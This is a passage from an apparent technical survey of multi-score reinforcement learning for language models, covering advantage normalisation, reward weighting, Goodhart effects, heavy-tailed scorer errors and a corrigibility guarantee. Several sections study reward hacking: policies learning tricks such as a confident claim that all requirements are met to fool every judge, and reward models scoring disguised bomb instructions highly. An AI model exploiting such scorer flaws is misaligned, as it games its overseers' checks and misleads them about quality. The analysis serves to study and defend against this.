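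In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call software tools, using two scores. The first ranged from −3 to 3 and measured how well each call matched the correct one. The second was 0 or 1, depending on whether the format was right. Averaged over five runs on a standard test, the model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and used the right format 80.7% and 76.3% of the time, respectively. The gaps were smaller for the model with 3 billion parameters, which reached 40.9% accuracy with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and used the right format 82.2% and 81.6% of the time.

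They also tried GRPO without the division, which some developers prefer. The smaller model never learned the format (0%), even though this apparently simpler fix gives larger advantages for totals of 0 and 2 than for totals of 0 and 1. A likely reason is that format differences are small compared with differences on a scale from −3 to 3. With the division, a group whose outputs differ only in format still produces a full-sized update.

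In the mathematics experiment, the scores were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students, the results were as follows, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
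| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO kept more answers within the length limit than the other method in all 15 comparisons, which covered five mathematics tests and three models. It was more accurate in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. Its advantage in accuracy was mostly confined to the smallest model and to AIME, and on AIME both methods left every model less accurate than before.

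For coding, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on two scores, one for the share of tests its programs passed and one for length. GDPO had the higher pass rate on all four benchmarks, by 1 to 3 points. When they added a third score for running without errors, the two methods' pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and ran over the length limit less often.

### Spread, overlap and difficulty

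Under GRPO, score k's contribution to the total has a standard deviation of wₖ·std(rₖ). If brevity varies six times as much as correctness within a group, it has six times the influence at equal weights. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured this in a model they trained without an answer key. One score was the share of the model's other answers that agreed with a given answer, and the other was the model's confidence in its own words. When they added the scores before standardising, the confidence score affected the updates about ten times as much as the agreement score, and accuracy suffered. Standardising each score separately removes this distortion.

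It doesn't remove the effect of overlap. When two scores rise and fall together, an output that does well on one usually does well on the other and gets credit twice. Following the set-up in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), let ρⱼₖ be the correlation between scores j and k after separate standardisation. The covariance of the summed advantage with score k is then

Σⱼ wⱼρⱼₖ.

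If three scores each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and the first two have a correlation of 0.9 while the third is uncorrelated with both, their covariances with the weighted sum are 1.9, 1.9 and 1. The update therefore follows each of the first two scores almost twice as closely as the third. Adding a second completeness scorer, for example, also reduces the relative influence of a brevity score.

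One remedy is *whitening*, which removes the correlations between scores before they are added, as in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026). But whitening can also distort the weights. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.9 and the developer applies weights of 1 and 0.5 after the usual symmetric whitening. The final advantage is then 1.33 times the first standardised score minus 0.25 times the second. If two outputs are equal on the first score, training therefore favours the one that does worse on the second.

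Differences in difficulty between scores distort the weights even when scale and overlap are under control. In the mathematics runs, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps under both methods, and correctness fell while the length score rose. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 points. There was a clear effect only at 0.25. Presumably a smaller weight slows the policy's progress on an easy score, but 500 steps are still more than enough to reach the maximum.

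A gate that gave a short answer the length score only if it was also correct worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% the model started with. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. GRPO with the same gate reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of answers too long. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily loosened the limit, so changing the weight had roughly the effect a developer would expect. The gate probably helps because the policy can no longer take the easy route of earning reward for short wrong answers.

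*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, also recommends gating secondary scores behind correctness. Its evidence is four attempts at separate standardisation, none of which beat a baseline with a gated total. It attributes the first result, from a run with five scores, to the other scores diluting correctness. The runs are weak evidence against separate standardisation, since one ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable. But dilution does follow from the formula, because with five equally weighted scores that don't overlap, correctness supplies only a fifth of the variance.

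### Scores that have little left to teach

Standardising each score separately can also give a rare failure too much weight late in training, when one score is almost perfect. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem. Eight are correct, and only one, a correct answer, is too long. After standardisation, each answer scores +1 or −1 for correctness, but the overlong answer scores −3.87 for length because length failures are so rare. With equal weights, the correct but overlong answer totals −2.87 before the batch step, while a short wrong answer totals only −0.74. GRPO adds the scores before standardising them, so it treats the two answers as equally good.

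He, Bi and colleagues (2026) respond in *SAW* by changing the weights at every step, making each score's weight proportional to its *coefficient of variation*, which is its standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. For a pass/fail score with pass rate p, this is √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 when 10% of outputs pass and about 0.1 when 99% do. If the 16 answers are typical of the batch, SAW reduces the length weight to about a quarter of the correctness weight, and the correct but overlong answer ends up exactly average.

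SAW needs only means and standard deviations, and added less than 3% to the time per training step. A rival method that compares the scores' gradients added about 160% to 190%. But the coefficient of variation depends on where a scale's zero is, which is awkward for reward models because their zero is arbitrary. He and colleagues list this as a limitation. They tested SAW with only two scores at a time.

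Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the distance from the top of the scale instead. If s is a score's average over the batch, as a fraction of its range, they replace its weight w with

w(1 − s)^γ.

The main comparison uses γ = 0.75. If two scores have equal original weights, one averaging 0.95 then has about a sixth of the influence of one averaging 0.45. In the example of the 16 answers, the correct but overlong answer now gets a small positive advantage, and the wrong answers still get negative ones.

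Compared with GDPO, this improved accuracy in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, but in 10 of them more answers exceeded the length limit. The formula shifts effort away from scores that are already high, but does not require them to stay high. If the medical assistant's caution score averaged 0.98, its weight would fall by about 95%, and training could reduce caution to raise another score. The weight would recover only after the policy had become less cautious, which is a real drawback for a safety score.

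*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary weighted total as the numerator and changes only the denominator. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a score on a large scale can dominate it. In the paper's example with three scores, the third accounts for 91% of the sum. *CorrGRPO* instead divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, which don't depend on scale.

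An appendix to the paper shows that CorrGRPO's denominator multiplies all the advantages for one prompt by the same positive number. It therefore can't change which outputs training prefers, and a score that dominates the total still dominates it. It only changes how much each prompt counts relative to other prompts. With a single score, the correlations sum to 1 and the division has no effect. On four coding benchmarks, CorrGRPO's average pass rate still beat GRPO's by 0.8 to 4.2 points at every model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Those gains must come from the size of the updates rather than from a fairer balance between scores. Adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO did not improve results, as the average was 48.2% with it and 48.9% without it.

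### Where the results disagree

The papers on the new methods all use GRPO or GDPO as a baseline, so their results also serve as independent tests of NVIDIA's claim that GDPO is consistently better.

| Source | Task | Parameters | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling | 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | | 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, newer test version | 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% |
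| | | 3B | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding | 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | | 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | | 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | | 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 7B | 33.2% | 42.6% |

The largest gap is the least trustworthy, because the GRPO run in that comparison also had a format score and a KL penalty that the GDPO run lacked. In the other comparisons, GDPO's advantage ranges from slightly negative to about 2.6 points. GDPO seems to help when scores have very different scales, as in tool calling, but not reliably.

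The same mathematics experiment compared the newer methods in one codebase. SAW averaged 47.4% and saturation reweighting 49.9%. Standard deviations between runs were about 2 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. Both clearly beat GDPO's 42.6%. The untrained model scored 47.8%, but it used 2,212 tokens per answer, compared with about 855 for SAW or saturation reweighting.

### Magnified noise

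Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback that matters particularly for learned scorers, because their scores contain noise. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each score as r = f + ε, where f is the output's true quality and ε is grading noise with variance τ². The variance within a group is then roughly Var(f) + τ². The division rescales this variance to 1 in every group, whether it came from quality or from noise.

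Suppose a grader's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. On a hard question, the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.30, so noise makes up only 3% of the variance in scores. On an easy question, the answers are all about equally good and their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.02, so noise makes up 86%. GRPO makes equally large updates for both questions. If it subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the typical advantage on the easy question would be less than a fifth as large as on the hard one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, halving the variance of a prompt's rewards doubles the lower bound on the error of its standardised update.

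Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, using a reward model to score the answers. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. They also trained a version that multiplies each answer's quality score by a score for how much it differs from the other answers. Removing the division from this version raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6% to 55.2% and the number of distinct answers per prompt from 3.35 to 5.49, while the change in the creative-writing result was within the margin of error. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with an exact answer check, which fits the argument, since those scores contain no noise.

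These results point in the opposite direction from NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment, where removing the division ruined the format, but the two are compatible. The tool-calling scores came from exact rules, so even a small difference in score reflected a real difference between outputs, whereas a small difference between two reward-model scores may be noise. GDPO makes the problem worse for any single noisy score because it rescales each score separately to the same spread, so a caution score that barely varies gets as large a share of the update as correctness.

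Adaptive weights don't fully solve this. Wang and colleagues set 30% of the length scores to zero at random, which lowers the average and makes a nearly perfect score look as though it has room to improve. Training had improved correctness by about 10 to 12 points before this corruption, which reduced the gain by 5.9 points for GDPO, 2.3 for SAW and 2.1 for saturation reweighting. DVAO, another adaptive method, which uses the variance of the rewards, lost 10.2 points, almost its entire gain. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

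All of these methods calculate weights from the averages, spreads or correlations of the scores, and a score can vary because the outputs differ or because the grader is inconsistent. A developer can estimate the inconsistency, τ², by grading some outputs twice and taking half the average squared difference between the two grades. This measures only random noise. It doesn't detect a consistent bias, such as a slightly higher mark for every confident answer, because the bias affects both grades equally.

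## How the errors of several scorers combine under optimisation

Training rewards an output for its score, and every learned score is part quality and part error. For output y and quality i, write

sᵢ(y) = qᵢ(y) + eᵢ(y),

where sᵢ is the score, qᵢ the true quality on the same scale and eᵢ the scorer's error. A weighted sum splits in the same way. The total score is S = Q + E, where Q = Σ wᵢqᵢ is total true quality and E = Σ wᵢeᵢ is total error, assuming that the weights express what the developer wants. An error that is the same for every output does no harm, because it raises all the totals equally. The trouble comes from errors that differ between outputs, since training can then raise S by raising E.

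### The worst case

Suppose scorer i is never wrong by more than εᵢ on any output. Let y* be the output with the highest true quality and ŷ the one with the highest score. The *regret* is the true quality lost by picking ŷ instead of y*. Together, the scorers can underrate y* by at most Σ wᵢεᵢ and overrate ŷ by at most the same amount. Since ŷ scored at least as high as y*,

Q(y*) − Q(ŷ) ≤ 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ.

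If four scorers each have a weight of 0.25 and are accurate to within 0.1, the regret is at most 0.2. It reaches 0.2 only if all four underrate the best answer by 0.1 and overrate the selected answer by 0.1.

The minimum rule has a similar bound. Errors can move the lowest score by at most the largest εᵢ, so the regret, measured by the lowest true quality, is at most twice the largest εᵢ. A gate has no such bound, because a tiny error near its threshold can change the winner.

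In long tasks, an agent may collect a score at every step, with each later step counting for less by a discount factor γ. Errors of up to ε per step then add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), and the bound on regret becomes 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ/(1 − γ), which is a hundred times larger when γ = 0.99. The largest possible total score grows by the same factor, so the regret need not be a larger share of it. But if success depends on one or two steps, small errors on all the others can together outweigh the scores on those steps.

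### The optimizer's curse

Errors are usually smaller than the worst case, but selection still favours lucky ones, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value therefore disappoints on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof:

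S(ŷ) − Q(ŷ) ≥ S(ŷ) − Q(y*) ≥ S(y*) − Q(y*).

The first step holds because y* has the highest true quality, and the second because ŷ has the highest score. The right-hand side is the error on y*, a fixed output, and this error averages zero. The error on ŷ therefore averages zero or more.

If the options are equally good and the errors are normal and independent, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and by 1.54 with ten. The effect is smaller when the options really differ. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. (The original paper put this figure at 0.22, an error that Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right.)

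As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse makes estimates overoptimistic but does not necessarily lead to bad decisions. If the scorer is equally noisy on every output, the highest-scoring output is still the best choice. Selection can go wrong when scores are noisier for some outputs than for others. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An ordinary answer scores 2.0, with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange one scores 2.5, with an error variance of 4. The best estimate of true quality multiplies each score by 1/(1 + error variance), which gives 1.6 for the ordinary answer and 0.5 for the strange one, so choosing the higher-scoring answer would be a mistake.

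Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, and it removes the disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. This is a serious problem for learned scorers, because developers know least about the error variance on the unusual outputs where they most need it.

Correlated errors can help or hurt, depending on whether they are correlated across answers or across scorers. If one scorer overrates every answer to a prompt, the errors largely cancel when the answers are compared. Smith and Winkler show that this kind of correlation reduces disappointment, the amount by which the chosen answer falls short of its score. Errors add up when several scorers overrate the same answer.

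### Four qualities and four scorers

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the policy's outputs vary in four qualities, each with a true variance of 1. Each quality has its own scorer with an error variance of 0.25. All the variables are normal, the errors don't depend on quality, and every weight is 1. As with a single scorer, the share of an average gain that is error depends only on the variances:

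Var(E) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)).

With n scorers, Var(Q) = n(1 + (n − 1)ρ_q) and Var(E) = 0.25n(1 + (n − 1)ρ_e), where ρ_q is the correlation between any two true qualities and ρ_e is the correlation between any two scorers' errors. The last two columns show the average gains from picking the best of 100 outputs.

| Case | Var(Q) | Var(E) | Share that is error | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
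| Everything independent | 4.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Errors correlate at 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 38% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| True qualities correlate at −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 38% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Both | 1.6 | 2.5 | 61% | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Shared errors increase the gain in score and reduce the gain in true quality. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the scorers with shared errors were working better.

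If the scorers are equally good and all the qualities and errors are independent, error's share of the gain stays at 20% however many scorers are added, because Var(Q) and Var(E) grow at the same rate. If the scorers share flaws, so that their errors correlate at 0.5, the share rises from 20% for one scorer to 58% for ten and 72% for twenty. Real trade-offs between the qualities also raise the share, because they leave less true quality to gain. If the qualities correlate at −0.2, the share is 56% with five of them, and with six the true qualities cancel exactly, so the whole gain is error. If the qualities instead correlate at 0.5, the share for four scorers falls to 9%.

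The correlation of 0.5 between errors is only an illustration, but a shared base model or shared training data could easily lead scorers to make the same mistakes.

A trade-off can also lower one of the qualities in the sum. Suppose caution correlates at −0.4 with each of the other three qualities, which are independent of one another. The share of error is again 38%, but picking the best of 100 outputs now lowers caution by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. This can happen even if the caution scorer is excellent, because outputs with high totals tend to be less cautious than average.

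All these figures assume that errors don't depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. For normal variables, the share of a gain that is real becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is Var(Q), b is Var(E) and c is the covariance between Q and E. A negative c means that the scorers tend to underrate good outputs and overrate bad ones. The covariance can't be larger in size than √(ab), so a + c is always positive when a is larger than b, and true quality keeps rising. This covers the first three rows of the table. In the last row b is larger, and if quality and error correlate below −0.8, true quality falls as the score rises. Shared flaws and trade-offs together therefore make overoptimisation possible even when no single error is extreme.

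### When every verdict has to be right

Pass/fail scorers raise a different problem when an output must meet every criterion, because every verdict must then be right. Suppose twenty judges each check one criterion and are right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all twenty are right on only about 36% of outputs (0.95²⁰). At 99% accuracy each, the figure is 82%.

The *union bound* holds however the errors overlap. If judge i is wrong with probability δᵢ, then

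P(at least one wrong) ≤ Σ δᵢ.

If each of twenty judges is wrong on 5% of outputs, the upper bound on how often at least one is wrong is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee that all twenty are right on 95% of outputs, each judge's error rate can be at most 0.25%. The bound overstates the combined error rate when errors overlap. If the judges with 5% error rates were always wrong on the same outputs, all twenty would be right on the other 95%.

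Shared errors therefore seem to be an advantage here, but only for unselected outputs. Selection makes matters worse in two ways. First, it keeps the outputs that pass, and on a hard criterion most of these may have passed by mistake. If 1% of the policy's outputs meet a criterion, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for outputs that meet it and for those that don't, only 16% of the outputs that pass meet it.

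Training can find outputs that fool many judges at once. Suppose twenty judges each check one criterion, and the starting policy meets each criterion half the time, independently. About one output in a million meets all twenty, and a policy that writes only such outputs has a KL divergence of 13.9 nats from the starting policy. Now suppose one output in a thousand contains a trick that makes every judge pass it, perhaps a confident closing statement that all the requirements have been met. Writing only outputs with the trick takes 6.9 nats, and about 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs that pass all twenty checks use it. If the judges' errors were independent, and each judge passed one failing output in twenty, fooling all of them would take about 60 nats. Shared errors thus make it more likely that all the verdicts on an ordinary output are right, but they also make it much easier for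 training to find outputs that every judge wrongly passes.

### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors are extremely unlikely if errors are normally distributed, but some scorers may make them more often. Suppose true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and all the scorers are accurate except one, which mistakenly adds 10 points to one output in 10,000. The best of 100 outputs has an average true quality of about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 2.9, but the average falls to 1.6 for the best of 10,000. With 100,000 outputs, the winner is almost always one of the ten or so that received the extra points, so the winning score is above 11 but average true quality is only 1.5. Quality starts to recover with a million outputs, because there are about a hundred with the mistake to choose from.

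Quality may never recover if there is always a rarer and larger error to find. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as in a power law, where it might shrink like 1/x³. When two independent normal errors have a very large sum, both are usually large, but for most heavy-tailed distributions, a very large sum almost always comes from one very large error.

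Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when such errors take over. Split the total score into X, one scorer's error, and V, everything else. Suppose that

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite average
- X has a heavy tail of the kind just described, where a single large term explains a large sum
- V's tail is thinner by more than a factor of x.

Then, as the required score rises, the average of V among the outputs that reach it returns to the average over all outputs, so extreme selection achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues take V to be the true quality behind a single score, but the proof also holds if V includes the other scores in a weighted sum. Combining three perfect scorers with a fourth that has power-law errors therefore doesn't prevent the problem. Giving the fourth a smaller weight delays it but doesn't remove it.

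If X's tail is thinner than every exponential, as a normal tail is, and true quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine cases in between, again with errors independent of quality:

| True quality | Error | True quality under stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
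| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail | Rises, then falls back much later |

Quality falls in the third case because a power-law error that lifts an output past the threshold tends to overshoot in proportion to the error needed. An output that needed an error of 10 tends to overshoot by twice as much as one that needed 5. Worse outputs need larger errors, so they tend to overshoot by more and rank higher. The score and true quality are then negatively correlated among the top scorers.

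El-Mhamdi and Hoang use such cases to derive a rough limit on selection. If the score and true quality have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller share of outputs than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be harmful. This limit is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the four-quality example with everything independent, the correlation is 0.89, and picking the best of 100 works well because the errors are normal. With power-law errors and the same correlation, a cautious developer would keep about half the outputs. The correlation on ordinary outputs is therefore not enough to determine how strongly a developer can safely optimise against a score.

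A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x³. A policy can copy the starting policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise write outputs with errors above 10,000. This adds at least 10 points to the average score at a KL of about 0.02 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would take a KL of 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL.

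They also state that if quality and error are independent and both have light (that is, not heavy) tails, true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This condition seems too loose. Suppose the error's tail shrinks like e^(−x) and quality's like e^(−2x). As the penalty weakens, the average error grows without limit, while average quality rises from 0.5 towards a limit of 1.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting, because using the best one 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring, but they are weak evidence about rare errors, because 16,000 samples are unlikely to include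 a mistake that occurs once in a million outputs. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, and they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

If the tails are light, something else must explain why the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In their example, quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is perfect except on outputs with quality between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from this group. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of true quality under extreme selection as 0, but it is 1, because the best outputs in the group need the smallest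 errors to reach an extreme score. Their conclusion still holds, since true quality stops growing. If the noisy outputs are instead those with quality between −2 and −1, extreme selection ends with a true quality of −1, which is worse than no selection. A learned scorer could easily behave like this if it was least reliable on strange, poor outputs.

Optimisation can do even more damage when errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on true quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a thicker tail where quality is lower. Selection then lowers true quality without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors mostly occur on poor outputs, and true quality falls towards its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the required score. A larger b means a thinner tail, so a thinner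 tail makes quality fall faster in this example. The result depends on a particular link between quality and error, but it shows that the thickness of the tail alone doesn't determine the effect on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the effect of combining several proxies for one goal as an open problem.

True reward can also fall when the proxy reward has no random error. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small artificial environments on proxy rewards that differed from the true one. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. In their explanation, training moves through the polytope of achievable results in the direction of the proxy. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the first steps usually raise the true reward. When the path reaches a face of the polytope,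 it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The 19.3% depends on how the experimenters generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

### Why good test results are not enough

The worst-case bound needs a limit on the error for every output, but developers measure the average error on test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) examines when a low average error guarantees a good policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L.

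Any distribution that covers every possible output is safe if ε is small enough. A sufficient condition is

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × d × L,

where R is the reward for one step, J is a policy's total reward and d is the probability of the rarest output in the data. For single replies, the factors before d come to about 0.7 at most. If the rarest reply has a probability of one in a billion and the developer allows a regret of 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000001% of the reward scale. Most possible replies are far rarer than one in a billion, and Fluri and colleagues prove that no condition of this form can be looser by more than a factor of √2.

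They also prove a converse. If the outputs of some bad policy make up less than ε of the data, the distribution is unsafe, because a reward model can give those outputs the highest score, be perfect on everything else and still have an average error below ε. Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Bomb instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space would hardly ever appear in the training data, so a reward model could score them highly without doing noticeably worse on a test. If at least 1/ε bad policies write completely different outputs, no data distribution is safe, because at least one of those policies must have a share of ε or less. For an average error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Penalising distance from the starting policy doesn't rule out the problem, although the bad outputs then have to be rarer.

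These results show that a low test error alone doesn't guarantee low regret. They concern the worst reward model that fits the data, and don't show that training will produce it. Neural networks usually generalise better than the worst case, and Fluri and colleagues call the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

Using several scorers helps against a fault only if more than one of them can detect it. In the ibuprofen example, only the correctness scorer is likely to notice that the breezy answer is dangerous. If its training data contain no answers of that kind, good training data for the brevity and completeness scorers won't help. Two scorers that both check for danger offer real protection if their training data have different gaps, but little if they learned from the same examples.

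### A guarantee for scores in strict priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) derives a guarantee for an agent with five learned scores. A *corrigible* agent accepts correction and shutdown. In order of priority, the scores cover waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. To imitate this strict order, Nayebi uses a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ > … > α₅ that are far enough apart, and limits the task score to between −B and B.

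The guarantee depends on three safety margins:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, the least the true total gains when the agent waits instead of acting without approval
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, the same for telling the truth instead of lying
- Δ₃ = kα₄ − 2Bα₅, the same for avoiding an irreversible effect, where k is the smallest penalty for one.

For a single decision, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or causes an irreversible effect is at most

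C(ε_plan + 4ε_model), with C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

Here ε_plan is how far the agent falls short of the best policy, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned total.

The proof resembles the worst-case argument for regret. Suppose the agent acts without approval with probability P. If it waited instead, the true total would rise by at least PΔ₁. The total can't rise by more than the agent's shortfall, so P is at most the shortfall divided by Δ₁. The same argument bounds the probabilities of lying and of irreversible effects. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the three happens is at most the sum of their bounds.

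The factor of 4 is larger than necessary. Nayebi defines ε_plan as a shortfall in true utility, which already includes any damage from errors in the learned scores, so the bound holds without a model error term. But developers can't measure that shortfall. If ε_plan is instead the shortfall on the learned total, which they can estimate, errors in the learned scores can add at most 2ε_model to the true shortfall, so the factor should be 2.

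The bound still requires very accurate scores. With weights of 50, 30, 20, 10 and 1, B = 1 and k = 0.5, the margins are 48, 28 and 3, and C is 0.39. If each score can be wrong by ε, the total can be wrong by 111ε. Even with perfect planning and a factor of 2, the failure probability is then at most about 87ε. Keeping this bound below 1% requires every score to be accurate to about 0.0001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Larger weights don't help by themselves, because multiplying them all by ten also multiplies both the margins and the error in the total by ten.

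The most questionable assumption is that this accuracy holds on every possible history of what the agent and the human see and do. The paper's abstract describes the scores as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose the truthfulness score is completely wrong on one history in a million, giving +1 instead of −1. Its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but its largest error is 2. With a weight of 20, that adds 40 to the error in the total, and the bound on the failure probability rises far above 1. Fluri and colleagues' results show that this matters because optimisation may select a policy that produces exactly the histories the test data missed. Nayebi accurately describes the remaining problem as one of data coverage and generalisation, though for learned scorers that is most of the problem.

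The priority order still offers some protection. If developers clip the learned task score to its permitted range, no error in it can outweigh the higher-priority scores, though errors in those scores remain dangerous.

The guarantee weakens quickly over several steps. Unless the developer clips rewards further, Nayebi's conditions require a discount factor γ below 1/3 even in the best case, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than a fifty-thousandth of an immediate one. The bound also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step, because late mistakes hardly affect the discounted total, so a nearly optimal agent can make them often. With γ close to 1/3, ten steps multiply the bound by about 30,000.

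## Several scorers for one quality: averaging, worst case and shared errors

A developer who doesn't trust one correctness scorer can train five, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores. All five estimate the same quality, so the developer doesn't have to decide how to weigh correctness against brevity when combining them. The aim is only to estimate correctness better than one scorer could, especially on the outputs that training favours.

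### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For an output with scores s₁, …, sₙ from n members, they are

- the mean, m = (1/n) Σ sᵢ
- the minimum, minᵢ sᵢ
- the mean minus a disagreement penalty, m − λv, where v = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − m)² is the variance of the members' scores and λ sets the size of the penalty.

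Suppose five correctness scorers grade three answers to the ibuprofen question on a reward-model scale, and λ is 0.5 (the scores are invented):

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Odd | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 3.6 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Confident | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

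Plain is correct. Odd is wrong but contains a phrase that the fifth scorer greatly overrates. Confident is also wrong, and all five scorers overrate it because it sounds sure. The mean ranks Odd above Plain, while the other two rules rank Plain above Odd. All three rules rank Confident first because the scorers agree on it.

The variance penalty works better against large errors by a single member than against small ones. If four members agree and the fifth scores an answer δ points too high, the mean rises by 0.2δ and the variance by 0.16δ². With λ = 0.5, the total changes by 0.2δ − 0.08δ², so any error below 2.5 points still raises it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the standard deviation instead. The same error then changes the total by 0.2δ − 0.4δ, which is always a loss of 0.2δ. But the answer also loses points when the fifth member's higher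 score is correct and the other four are too low.

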